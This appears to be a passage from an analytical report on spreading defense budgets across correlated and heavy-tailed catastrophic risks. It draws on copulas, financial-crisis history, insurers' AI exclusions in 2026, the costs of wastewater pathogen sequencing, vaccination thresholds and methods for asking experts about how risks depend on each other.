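Investors and insurers hold many risks at once so that no single loss can ruin them. This protects them poorly if the worst losses tend to come together, or if one loss can be larger than all the others combined. Both problems could also affect a defense portfolio. (Numbers without a named source are illustrations, as before.)

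### Copulas and tail dependence

Markowitz's formula describes the link between two risks with a single number, their correlation. But two pairs of risks with the same correlation can have very different chances of causing extreme losses together. Statisticians describe this difference with a copula. An analyst first works out how likely each size of loss is for each risk separately, then replaces each loss with its rank, so a loss worse than 99% of possible outcomes has a rank of 0.99. The copula gives the chance of each combination of ranks, such as both being above 0.99.

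Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to arrive together, even when ordinary losses do not. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) defines it as a limit:

tail dependence = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(second rank > u, given that first rank > u)

If the limit is 0, sufficiently extreme losses almost never coincide. If it is 0.25, even the most extreme loss from one risk comes with an equally extreme loss from the other a quarter of the time.

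The Gaussian copula, which comes from the normal distribution, has zero tail dependence for any correlation below 1. The one-factor model used earlier for AI threats has this copula. The Student t copula has a second parameter, ν, called the degrees of freedom. One way to produce it is to take two correlated normal quantities and multiply both by the same random number, which is usually near 1 but occasionally large. A large multiplier turns two moderate losses into two extreme ones. The tail dependence is

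2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where ρ is the correlation and T(z) is the chance that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below z. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the fraction under the root is 5 × 0.5/1.5 = 1.67, and its square root is 1.29. A Student t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.7% of the time, so the tail dependence is about 0.25.

The table shows how often the second of two catastrophes happens, given that the first does.

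| Chance of each catastrophe | Independent | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | Student t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The choice of copula hardly matters for threats with a 10% chance, but for threats with a 0.1% chance, both catastrophes happen together about five times as often under the Student t copula as under the one-factor model. A planner who uses the one-factor model for very rare threats is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that they seldom strike together.

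Ordinary data may not reveal the mistake. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* explains that the Gaussian and Student t copulas are hard to tell apart statistically when the correlation is moderate and ν is large. A low correlation does not guarantee safety either. According to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, the Student t distribution has some tail dependence at every correlation above −1. With ν = 4 and a correlation of zero, the tail dependence is still about 0.08.

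### Stock markets in bad months

Markets can easily appear to become more correlated in a crisis, as investors have long suspected they do, even when the true correlation hasn't changed. For example, two stock markets might have normally distributed returns with a constant correlation of 0.5. If an analyst splits the months into two halves by the size of one market's move, ignoring its direction, the correlation is 0.21 in the half with small moves and 0.62 in the half with large moves.

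Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, avoided this error by comparing extreme returns with what a normal distribution would produce. They used monthly returns from 1959 to 1996 for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The correlation between American and British returns was 0.52 over all months. It was 0.19 for returns at least 10 percentage points above average, close to the 0.21 expected under a normal distribution, and 0.68 for returns at least 10 points below average.

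The threshold for a large fall or rise was set separately for each market, to balance bias against the small number of extreme months. The average correlation between the American market and the other four was 0.505 for large falls and 0.124 for large rises. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. These estimates rest on only 16 to 25 months in each market's lower tail, but the October 1987 crash alone does not explain them, since the British market fell more than 10% in 19 different months.

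Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found the same pattern within the United States. When a group of stocks and the whole market both fell, their correlation was on average 11.6% higher than a normal distribution implied, while correlations in rising markets were not distinguishable from normal ones. They also considered a hypothetical investor who divides her money between two risky assets and a safe one, and who underestimates the risky assets' correlation in joint falls by 0.10. During periods of high correlation, she would need more than 1.2 cents per dollar of her wealth to compensate for choosing the wrong portfolio.

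Stocks fall together partly because frightened investors sell many of them at once. Nothing similar links a pathogen to a network intrusion, so the figures can't be applied to AI threats. But a planner who estimated the link between two threats from years without a serious attack could underestimate it in the same way.

### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold investors slices of the income. The lowest slice took the first losses, and the highest lost money only after defaults had wiped out the slices beneath it. The safety of the top slice therefore depended on how likely it was that a large share of the borrowers would default together. Banks and rating agencies often used Gaussian copula models to estimate that likelihood.

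The calculation resembles the one-factor model of AI threats, with mortgages in place of threats and the housing market as the common driver. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. This happens about 0.4% of the time if the correlation is 0.1, and about 4.3% of the time if it is 0.3. The expected share of defaults is 5% in both cases, so an investor who estimated the default rate correctly but got the correlation wrong could misjudge the top slice's chance of loss by a factor of eleven.

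House prices then fell across the United States, and many supposedly safe slices failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

Some journalists blamed the mathematics, as in a 2009 *Financial Times* article headlined "The formula that felled Wall Street." Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, answered such criticism by explaining the Gaussian copula's drawbacks and putting them in the context of the wider crisis. Their later presentation of the paper lists other causes, including rating agencies, competition that led firms to overlook risk, and banks that made loans in order to sell them. A bank that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it.

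The formula's weakness was already known. In 2000, Longin and Solnik described the zero tail dependence of the normal distribution as an established result. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Gaussian Copula and Modelling Practices in Investment Banking*, drew on 114 interviews with market participants to study how the models developed. Many modelers criticized the formula, and some denied that it was a proper model. Nearly all kept using it because their banks relied on it to communicate, control risk and set bonuses.

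The formula was therefore partly to blame, but a better copula would probably not have prevented the crisis. The example above has no tail dependence, so its elevenfold error comes from the wrong correlation alone. A bank could make that error with any copula if it estimated the correlation from years of rising house prices. A better copula would also have left banks with the same incentive to sell bad loans.

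### Heavy-tailed losses

Spreading can also fail when risks are completely independent. A loss has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power −a:

P(loss > x) = x^(−a), for x of at least 1

The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. The chance of a loss above 100 is 1 in 10,000 when a = 2 and 1 in 10 when a = 0.5. If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, because extreme losses are too large for their rarity to offset.

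Suppose an insurer can hold one such risk in full or half of each of two independent ones. For the average of two losses to exceed a very high level x, one of them almost always has to exceed 2x by itself. Each does so with probability (2x)^(−a), and either one is enough, so

P(average of two losses > x) ≈ 2 × (2x)^(−a) = 2^(1 − a) × x^(−a)

Splitting therefore multiplies the chance of an extreme loss by 2^(1 − a). If the insurer divides its exposure among ten risks, the multiplier is 10^(1 − a).

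| Tail exponent | Multiplier with two risks | Multiplier with ten risks |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

At a = 0.5, a single risk exceeds 10,000 units 1% of the time, while the average of two exceeds it 1.41% of the time. Averaging halves the insurer's share of each loss but exposes it to twice as many losses, and with a tail this heavy, half of an extreme loss is often still above the threshold.

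The approximation holds only for very high thresholds. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that when a is 1 or less, the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed every threshold above the minimum loss. The case of two equally weighted losses with a = 1 shows why. Every loss is at least 1, so the average exceeds x whenever at least one loss exceeds 2x − 1. The chance of this is

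1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²

which is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single loss exceeds x, whenever x is above 1. At x = 10, the average exceeds the threshold at least 10.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single loss.

Their theorem also covers losses that occur only if an event such as an earthquake happens. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) discusses later results for losses with different distributions. But the theorem cannot hold for losses with a finite average, except when they are all identical and splitting changes nothing. It also doesn't prove that a risk-averse person should avoid splitting, because expected utility is minus infinity whether or not they split.

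A society can't lose more than it has, so real losses are limited. Suppose the losses in the a = 0.5 example can't exceed 1 million units. Splitting still raises the chance of an average loss above 10,000 from 1% to about 1.4%. But it cuts the chance of an average loss above 600,000 from 0.13% to less than 0.001%, because both losses would have to exceed 200,000. Splitting therefore makes fairly large losses more common but the very worst ones much rarer. Whether splitting is better overall depends on how much worse a loss of 600,000 is than sixty losses of 10,000.

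### Why insurers may not pool catastrophes

Pooling can also fail because too few insurers take part. Imagine insurers that each have 9 units of capital and cover a different region, where a catastrophe has a 1% chance and costs 100 units. The catastrophes are independent, and insurers in a pool share every loss equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Cost to each insurer of one catastrophe | Chance of ruin for each insurer |
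|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 25 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1 | Less than one in a million |

A pool of 100 insurers would make each member almost perfectly safe, but in a small pool, a catastrophe that hits any member ruins them all. Pooling therefore doubles the risk of ruin for two insurers and raises it further for ten, so each insurer is safer alone unless many join at once.

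Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, call this kind of problem a nondiversification trap. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to share the risk through reinsurance (insurance for insurers), even though the market has enough capital to spread it fully. Traps can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what they invested. In the example, a catastrophe costs the owners of a lone insurer 9 units and its customers the other 91, so the owners have less reason to join a pool. A central agency may be able to help by getting enough insurers to join together.

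Pooling that makes each insurer safer can still be dangerous for society. In the pool of 25, each insurer fails 0.2% of the time instead of 1%, but all 25 fail together. If they had stayed separate, the chance of all 25 failing would be practically zero. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, model this conflict and find that society does best when firms share less risk than they would choose to, because mass collapse is then less likely. A shared AI defense tool can create a similar conflict if it makes each hospital safer but makes it more likely that all of them fail on the same day.

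### How insurers treat AI risk in 2026

Insurers worry about AI largely because one model can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Expected claims are $100 million. If the losses are independent, claims will almost always stay below $130 million. If they all come from the failure of one AI model that every company uses, there are no claims in 99% of years and $10 billion of claims in the other 1%. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive a year in which the model fails.

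According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims arising from one AI provider's error. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) cites an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. A thousand simultaneous claims of $40 million each would cost $40 billion, more than twice that amount.

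Insurers have responded by making it easier to exclude AI. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude it, although AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover harm to other people and their property. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

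Cyber policies are changing less. Reuters found in August 2026 that most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident caused by AI. But an executive at a Verisk subsidiary said some in the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which a single model contributes to losses at many organizations.

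Coverage written specifically for AI remains small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) reports that Munich Re sells a policy against AI model errors with limits of up to $50 million. It also reports that insurers specializing in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell AI policies, so they have an interest in high estimates. Aon says that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent," meaning the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to AI exclusions because it expects them to cause uncertainty and disputes.

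Correlation is only one reason for insurers' caution. They also have few past claims to set prices from, and it may be unclear who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm with access its owner gave it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by the economist Martin Eling, who found that insurers could manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. Failures that hit many organizations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little data were much harder to insure.

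### Sharing losses and reducing them

Insurance mostly moves losses between parties. If ten cities agree to share the cost of cyberattacks and one suffers 100 units of damage, each pays 10, and the total is still 100. If they had instead bought offline backups that halve the damage, the total would be 50. Insurers can also reduce losses by testing a company's AI system or requiring safeguards before agreeing to cover it. But payouts can't reverse deaths from a pandemic, and insurance would be useless after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive claims.

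This difference matters for the theorem about heavy tails. An insurer that adds half of a second risk takes on a danger it didn't have before, whereas a government already faces every threat in full, so how the theorem applies to a government depends on what its defenses do. The table compares three ways of defending against two independent threats with Pareto losses. For each, it gives the chance that total harm exceeds a very high level, divided by the chance that one undefended threat would exceed that level alone.

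| Defense | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Eliminate one threat | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the probability of both | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the harm from both | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Every defense in the table is better than none. If defenses lower the probability of an attack, as DNA screening does, spreading them over both threats is exactly as good as eliminating one, no matter how heavy the tails are. The theorem applies directly only to defenses that shrink the harm by a fixed proportion. Spreading those defenses over both threats leaves society facing half of each loss, like the insurer that splits its exposure, so at a = 0.5 eliminating one threat completely would be better.

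Heavy tails have the opposite implication for gains. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, proved that spreading money across independent profits with infinite-mean Pareto distributions raises the chance of exceeding any given profit, which favors diversifying even for an investor with no dislike of risk. Research on new defenses might have payoffs somewhat like this, with most projects achieving little and a few a great deal. If so, a funder would have a reason to support many research projects, even while concentrating its spending on existing defenses.

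The lesson about tail dependence carries over more directly because it concerns how threats behave, not who pays for them. A planner can check a defense portfolio by recalculating it with a Student t copula in place of the Gaussian one. If the preferred division of the budget changes, that choice depends on an assumption about joint extremes that can't be confirmed with data from calm years.

Governments also have to plan for losses that insurers refuse to cover. An insurer can exclude simultaneous failures of one AI model from its policies, but that doesn't make the failures less likely or less harmful. The cost would fall on the affected companies, their customers or, if the government stepped in, taxpayers. Some people in the industry have called for the US government to backstop AI liability. If the government agreed, it would save money whenever its defenses prevented a claim, and it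 could demand the same audits and safeguards that a private insurer would.

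## When is it better to concentrate the budget?

Dividing money among several defenses works well when the first units spent on each do the most good. A planner may do better to concentrate if the budget is too small to use up the best opportunity, if defenses achieve little until they reach a certain size, or if most of their cost comes before they deliver anything. (Numbers without a named source are again illustrations.)

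### When the budget is small

Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that people who care only about the recipients of their gifts should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor plans to give $100 to the aid organization CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger gave CARE $100 first, the donor probably wouldn't switch today's gift to the cancer charity. Her own $100 reduces CARE's need no more than the stranger's would, so it gives her no better reason to switch tomorrow.

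The argument can be written as a formula. Let U be the good that all the charities do together, and Δᵢ the donor's gift to charity i. For small gifts,

change in U ≈ (∂U/∂x₁)·Δ₁ + (∂U/∂x₂)·Δ₂ + … + (∂U/∂xₙ)·Δₙ

where ∂U/∂xᵢ is the marginal return of charity i. Gifts this small leave the marginal returns as they were, so every dollar does the most good at the charity with the highest one. *The one charity theorem* adds that uncertainty doesn't change the answer, because a donor can compare expected benefits.

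Markowitz's investor diversifies because the portfolio is her own wealth, and a bad year could ruin her. A small donor's gift is a tiny part of what society spends on protection, so dividing it across threats hardly changes how much society's losses vary.

Correlation can still change which defense a small donor should choose. In the earlier example of three threats whose harms compound, eliminating A saved 22 units when A was linked to B, and eliminating C saved 14. A donor who can stop only 1% of one threat would save 0.22 units by choosing A, 0.14 by choosing C and 0.18 by splitting the money between them.

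Whether a budget counts as small depends on how much each field already receives. Suppose biological and cyber defense each receive $100 million, and the next million would prevent 5 units of harm in biological defense and 4 in cyber defense. Suppose also that each field's marginal return is inversely proportional to its total budget. Biological defense's marginal return then falls to 4, equal to cyber defense's, when its budget reaches $125 million. A funder with up to $25 million should give it all to biological defense, while one with $100 million should give about $67 million to biological defense and $33 million to cyber defense.

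Landsburg's argument is therefore weaker for governments and very large foundations. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the same exception for very large gifts, and another for gifts to very small charities. A planner should therefore compare a grant with the budget of the program that receives it, as well as with the government's own. In September 2026, for example, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced £3 million over two years to expand PRISM, a program that looks for pathogens in wastewater. The sum is tiny for a government, but it is helping to turn PRISM from a development program into an England-wide system.

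### Defenses that need a minimum size

Concentrating the budget can be better when an even split would leave every defense below its minimum effective scale, the spending below which it achieves little or nothing. Suppose three threats each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each threat has its own defense, which halves that chance if it receives at least 30 units of money and does nothing otherwise. Without any defense, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.30. If a planner with 60 units gives 20 to each defense, the expected number stays at 0.30. Fully funding two defenses lowers it to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20.

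Dependence between the threats doesn't affect that total, but it can affect which two defenses to fund. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A and B both occur, C is independent of both, and each defense works independently of the others. If n catastrophes cause a loss of 100n² units, defending against A and B is better, because the expected loss is 24.5 units, compared with 26.5 for A and C. If a single catastrophe would be terminal, defending against A and C is better, because the chance of survival is 83.1%, compared with 82.1% for A and B.

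Few defenses start working at an exact sum. A more realistic assumption is that returns are S-shaped. Early money achieves little because it goes into planning and training, later money achieves much more, and eventually returns diminish. One such curve is

share of the threat stopped = x² / (x² + 30²)

where x is the money spent. A defense with 10 units stops 10% of its threat, one with 30 units stops 50%, and one with 60 units stops 80%. The table applies this curve to two defenses, each against a threat with an expected loss of 100 units.

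| Division of the budget | Harm prevented with 30 units | Harm prevented with 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to one defense | 50 | 80 |
| Two-thirds and one-third | 41 | 95 |
| Half each | 40 | 100 |

With 30 units, the even split satisfies the rule of equal marginal returns but is the worst possible division. Once the planner moves a unit from one defense to the other, the defense that gained it has the higher marginal return, so moving another unit helps even more. Because marginal returns can be equal at the worst division as well as the best, a planner who suspects S-shaped returns has to compare the total returns of different divisions.

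On this curve, the best division changes abruptly at a budget of about 42 units. Just below that, the planner should put everything into one defense, and just above it, fund both equally. A slightly larger budget can therefore justify taking nearly half the money from a defense that was working well.

### Set-up costs and learning

A program with high set-up costs delivers more for each unit spent as it grows. Suppose a monitoring program costs 20 units to set up and 1 unit for each city it covers. A budget of 60 units covers 40 cities at 1.5 units each, while 30 units covers only 10 cities at 3 units each. Splitting the 60 units equally between two such programs, each against a different threat, would cover 20 cities in total.

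Learning widens this gap, because staff get faster with practice and find cheaper ways to work. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization, also sequences wastewater. As its data grew, its reviewers risked getting more suspicious sequences than they could check. SecureBio (2026) reports that AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%. A program that closes after a year pays for the slow early period and gets little of the later improvement.

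Set-up costs also affect whether to finish a program that has already begun. Once the planner in the example has spent the first 20 units, each further city costs 1 unit to cover. That may be the best purchase available, even if the whole program was a poor choice at the start.

### How much sequencing an early warning takes

Wastewater monitoring provides some of the clearest figures on scale. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus nobody was looking for. But most of the fragments come from bacteria and other sources, so a laboratory must sequence an enormous number to find a few from any one human virus.

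*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimates the cost of detecting a virus using data from three earlier studies of American sewage. It counts a virus as detected once the laboratory has found 100 fragments of it. The table shows the yearly cost, at one site, of detecting a virus before it has infected a given share of the population.

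| Virus | Share infected by the time of detection | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2 | 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2 | 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | Over $1 billion |

Norovirus, which spreads through feces, is easier to find in sewage than SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Detecting norovirus at 0.01% instead of 1% takes about a hundred times as much sequencing, but in the lowest estimate it costs less than three times as much. Much of the cost of detection at 1% is for processing samples and running a sequencer at all, so a funder who bought only this later warning would still pay over a third of the price of the earlier one.

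The calculation for SARS-CoV-2 implies no minimum budget below which monitoring is useless. A laboratory that halves its sequencing detects the virus after about twice as many people have been infected. If infections double every week, the warning comes a week later. Each doubling of sequencing then makes the warning one week earlier, so spending on sequencing has ordinary diminishing returns.

What officials can do with the warning may create a sharper threshold. In a city of a million people, contact tracers might be able to follow 100 infections (0.01%), but probably not 10,000 (1%).

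The amount needed also depends on the purpose. In *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, Child and colleagues (2023) sequenced about 300 million pairs of fragments per sample, which was still too few to track changes in viral genomes reliably. It was enough to detect particular viruses, but a standard laboratory test could do the same for much less money.

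SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* gives a typical depth of about a billion pairs per sample for its American network. The network has found one case of measles in an area of more than a million people, and had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. SecureBio acknowledges not knowing how many cases the network missed, so these detections alone don't show how sensitive it is.

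A better method can matter more than a larger budget. Grimm and colleagues found that using probes to pick out respiratory viruses lowered the cost of catching SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% from $7.87 million to $287,000 in one study's data, and from $1.98 million to $69,100 in another's. But the probes help only with the viruses they target, and may make a system worse at finding unexpected ones.

In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national detection system. About $44 million would pay for nasal swabs at 20 American airports, which he estimates would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it infected 0.015% of air travelers. Another $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, which would detect a somewhat different set of pathogens before they infected 0.04%. Grimm worked for an organization that develops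 such systems, and his figures rest partly on simulations. They also suggest that a government could start with the $10 million part and get a useful warning without spending the full $100 million.

PRISM receives £1.5 million a year in new funding, or roughly $2 million. That is about the lowest estimate in the table of the cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% at a single site. Because PRISM builds on existing laboratories and sequencing has become cheaper, this comparison doesn't show that the program is too small. Its funders should still ask how early it could detect a new respiratory virus.

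### Vaccination and vaccine factories

The earlier example of an outbreak that shrank at 70% vaccination and grew at 64% had a threshold between the two. If each infected person would infect R₀ others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine gives a share v of people perfect immunity, the outbreak shrinks when

v > 1 − 1/R₀

With an R₀ of 3, as in that example, more than 67% of people need to be immune. With an R₀ of 15, a typical estimate for measles, the share is 93%.

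Vaccinating too few people to reach the threshold still helps, but each dose prevents more infections as coverage approaches it. In the standard epidemic model, if a share v of the population is vaccinated, the share z that eventually gets infected satisfies z = (1 − v)(1 − e^(−R₀z)). With an R₀ of 3, z is 94% if nobody is vaccinated, 58% if 30% of people are, 13% if 60% are, and zero at 67%. Doses beyond 67% prevent no further infections because the epidemic has already been prevented.

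Concentrating doses can therefore prevent more infections than sharing them equally. If two cities of a million people each have no travel between them and 667,000 doses in total, giving one city all the doses leads to about 940,000 infections, all in the other city, while splitting them equally leads to about 1.06 million. Few governments would openly leave one city without vaccine, and travel between the cities would change the result.

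Vaccine production has large fixed costs too. A factory produces nothing until it is complete, and it needs maintenance and trained staff every year it stands ready. For a large program, though, returns seem to diminish. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that half the recommended budget for COVID-19 would produce about 80% of the benefit. Their estimates cover capacity built during a pandemic, not the yearly cost of keeping factories ready between pandemics. A small country might be unable to afford its own factory but could pay for a share of one elsewhere.

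### Do cyber and information defenses have thresholds?

There seems to be no comparable measurement of a minimum budget for cyber or information defense, but some cyber defenses clearly have a minimum size within one organization. For example, having one person watch the alarms at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, because a week has 168 hours. A company that can afford only two people will leave the alarms unwatched for more than half the week.

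A minimum of five employees matters a lot to a small hospital but hardly at all to a national budget that can pay for thousands. Other cyber defenses, such as offline backups and software patches, provide some protection from the first dollar spent.

Manipulation could have a threshold, as a virus does, if each person who believed a false claim passed it on to more than one other. Reducing that number below one would then stop the claim from spreading. But this is only an analogy, and people can also encounter the claim through advertising or television. Without better evidence, a planner has little reason to assume that a small information program would achieve nothing.

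### Testing before concentrating

Uncertainty about a threshold can justify spreading the money. In the example of three defenses, suppose the planner thinks 20 units each might be enough. If it is, the even split would prevent 0.15 catastrophes, compared with 0.10 from funding two defenses with 30 units each. The even split therefore prevents more catastrophes in expectation if the chance that 20 units is enough exceeds two-thirds. If that chance is 50%, a pilot that showed beforehand whether 20 units is enough would raise the expected number of catastrophes prevented from 0.10 to 0.125.

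Funders can misjudge a pilot if they look only at its results, because a trial below the threshold will look like a failure. A better pilot measures what a larger program would need. Grimm and colleagues did this when they estimated how many fragments of a virus appear in sewage for a given number of infections, but they had too little data to measure rare signals such as influenza well.

A pilot can also succeed on a task that is too easy. UKHSA tested new methods for more than a year before expanding PRISM, and the methods successfully tracked norovirus. Grimm and colleagues estimate that detecting SARS-CoV-2 takes roughly 50 to 2,000 times as much sequencing as detecting norovirus. Success with norovirus therefore doesn't show that a system of the same size could catch a new respiratory virus early.

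Concentrating the budget can also fail entirely. Suppose each fully funded defense in the example has a 20% chance of being useless. Funding two would then prevent an expected 0.08 catastrophes, which is still better than giving all three too little money to work. But there would be a 4% chance of both failing if their failures were independent, and up to a 20% chance if they shared a flaw. A planner who funds only a few defenses therefore has more reason to check that they don't depend on the same AI model or supplier. And if one attacker could choose any of the three targets, he might just attack the one left undefended.

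### Coordination among funders

Several funders can each concentrate their budgets while their combined spending is spread widely. Suppose three funders have 30 units each and face the same three threats. If each fully funds a different defense, the expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If all three choose the same defense without consulting one another, it falls only to 0.25.

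The funders could also each give 10 units to every defense, which would again bring it down to 0.15. But if one funder withdrew, every defense would have only 20 units and none would work. If each funder had funded a different defense, the withdrawal would disable only one.

Small donors can make the opposite mistake if they all follow Landsburg's advice at once. In the earlier example, a hundred donors with $1 million each might all give everything to biological defense because it has the higher marginal return, although the best division of their $100 million is about two to one. They can avoid this by publishing their gifts as they make them, so later donors can see when cyber defense has become the better choice.

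A large funder's response can also change what a small gift achieves. If a ministry intends to pay whatever a program still needs, a foundation that gives the program $10 million saves the ministry $10 million and adds nothing to the program. To avoid this problem, the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised the foundation Good Ventures, considered committing in 2015 to pay only a fixed percentage of a charity's funding gap each year. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that this works less well if the unfilled part of the gap carries over to the next year.

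For example, a program might need $100 million, and a large funder might pay half of whatever is still missing each year. If nobody else gives, the large funder pays $50 million in the first year and $25 million in the second. If a small donor gives $10 million in the first year, $40 million is missing at the start of the second, so the large funder pays only $20 million, and half of the donation has replaced its money. The donation still does good if the large funder spends the $5 million it saved on another useful defense, so the small donor should find out what that would be.

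## How can dependence be estimated without historical data?

Even a thousand-year record would say little about how often two AI catastrophes coincide, so a planner has to rely on people's judgment. Asking them only for the probability of each threat is not enough, because the same separate probabilities are compatible with very different joint ones. (Numbers without a named source are illustrations, as before.) For two events, the limits are

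max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two events each have a 10% chance, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and it is 1% if they are independent. With four such threats, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

The separate probabilities also limit the correlation. If one event has a 10% chance and the other a 1% chance, their joint probability can't exceed 1%. Their correlation then can't exceed about 0.30, so an expert who puts it at 0.5 has made a mistake.

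### Ways to ask

The most direct approach is to ask an expert for a conditional probability, the chance of one event if another happens. Suppose the expert gives a severe cyberattack and a biological attack a 10% chance each over the next decade, and says the biological attack would have a 30% chance if the cyberattack happened. The joint probability is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, and the correlation is (0.03 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.22.

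The analyst can check this answer by calculating what it implies about decades without a cyberattack. A joint probability of 3% leaves a 7% chance of a biological attack without a cyberattack. Since the chance of a decade without a cyberattack is 90%, the chance of a biological attack in such a decade is 7/90, or 7.8%. If the expert finds that too low, she has to change one of her answers. If she had given a biological attack only a 2% chance overall, her answers would contradict each other, because the joint probability can't be higher than that.

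When asking experts how likely a biological attack is if a severe cyberattack occurs, the analyst also has to explain what "if" means. The cyberattack would be evidence that AI had become more capable or that safeguards were weak, and the conditional probability should reflect this evidence. Without that explanation, an expert may consider only whether the cyberattack would help cause a biological attack.

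Experts can also describe how two quantities vary together, such as the cyber and biological abilities of the best AI model in 2028. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the questions analysts use to get these descriptions. The table adapts five of them and gives the correct answers if the two abilities were unrelated, and if they followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5.

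| Method | Question | Answer if unrelated | Answer at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If cyber ability is above its median forecast, what is the chance that biological ability is above its own? | 50% | 67% |
| Joint probability | What is the chance that both are above their median forecasts? | 25% | 33% |
| Concordance | If cyber ability is higher in one possible future than in another, what is the chance that biological ability is too? | 50% | 67% |
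| Conditional percentile | If cyber ability is at the 90th percentile of its forecast, what percentile do you expect for biological ability? | 50th | 69th |
| Direct correlation | What is the correlation between them? | 0 | 0.5 |

Experts can judge concordance most easily when there is a population to draw from. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) give the example of two men chosen at random, where the lighter one is probably also the shorter one. For an endangered frog with a single population, an expert would have to imagine a second, independent population, so Clemen and Reilly consider the method less useful for one-time events. Experts would face the same problem with AI catastrophes.

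An analyst who asks an expert for a correlation has to specify which quantities are correlated. In the one-factor model of AI threats, if two catastrophes each have a 10% probability, a joint probability of 3% requires a correlation of about 0.46 between the threat levels but only 0.22 between the catastrophes themselves. If the expert gave 0.46 as the correlation between threat levels and the analyst applied it to the catastrophes, the analyst would calculate a joint probability of 5.1% instead of 3%.

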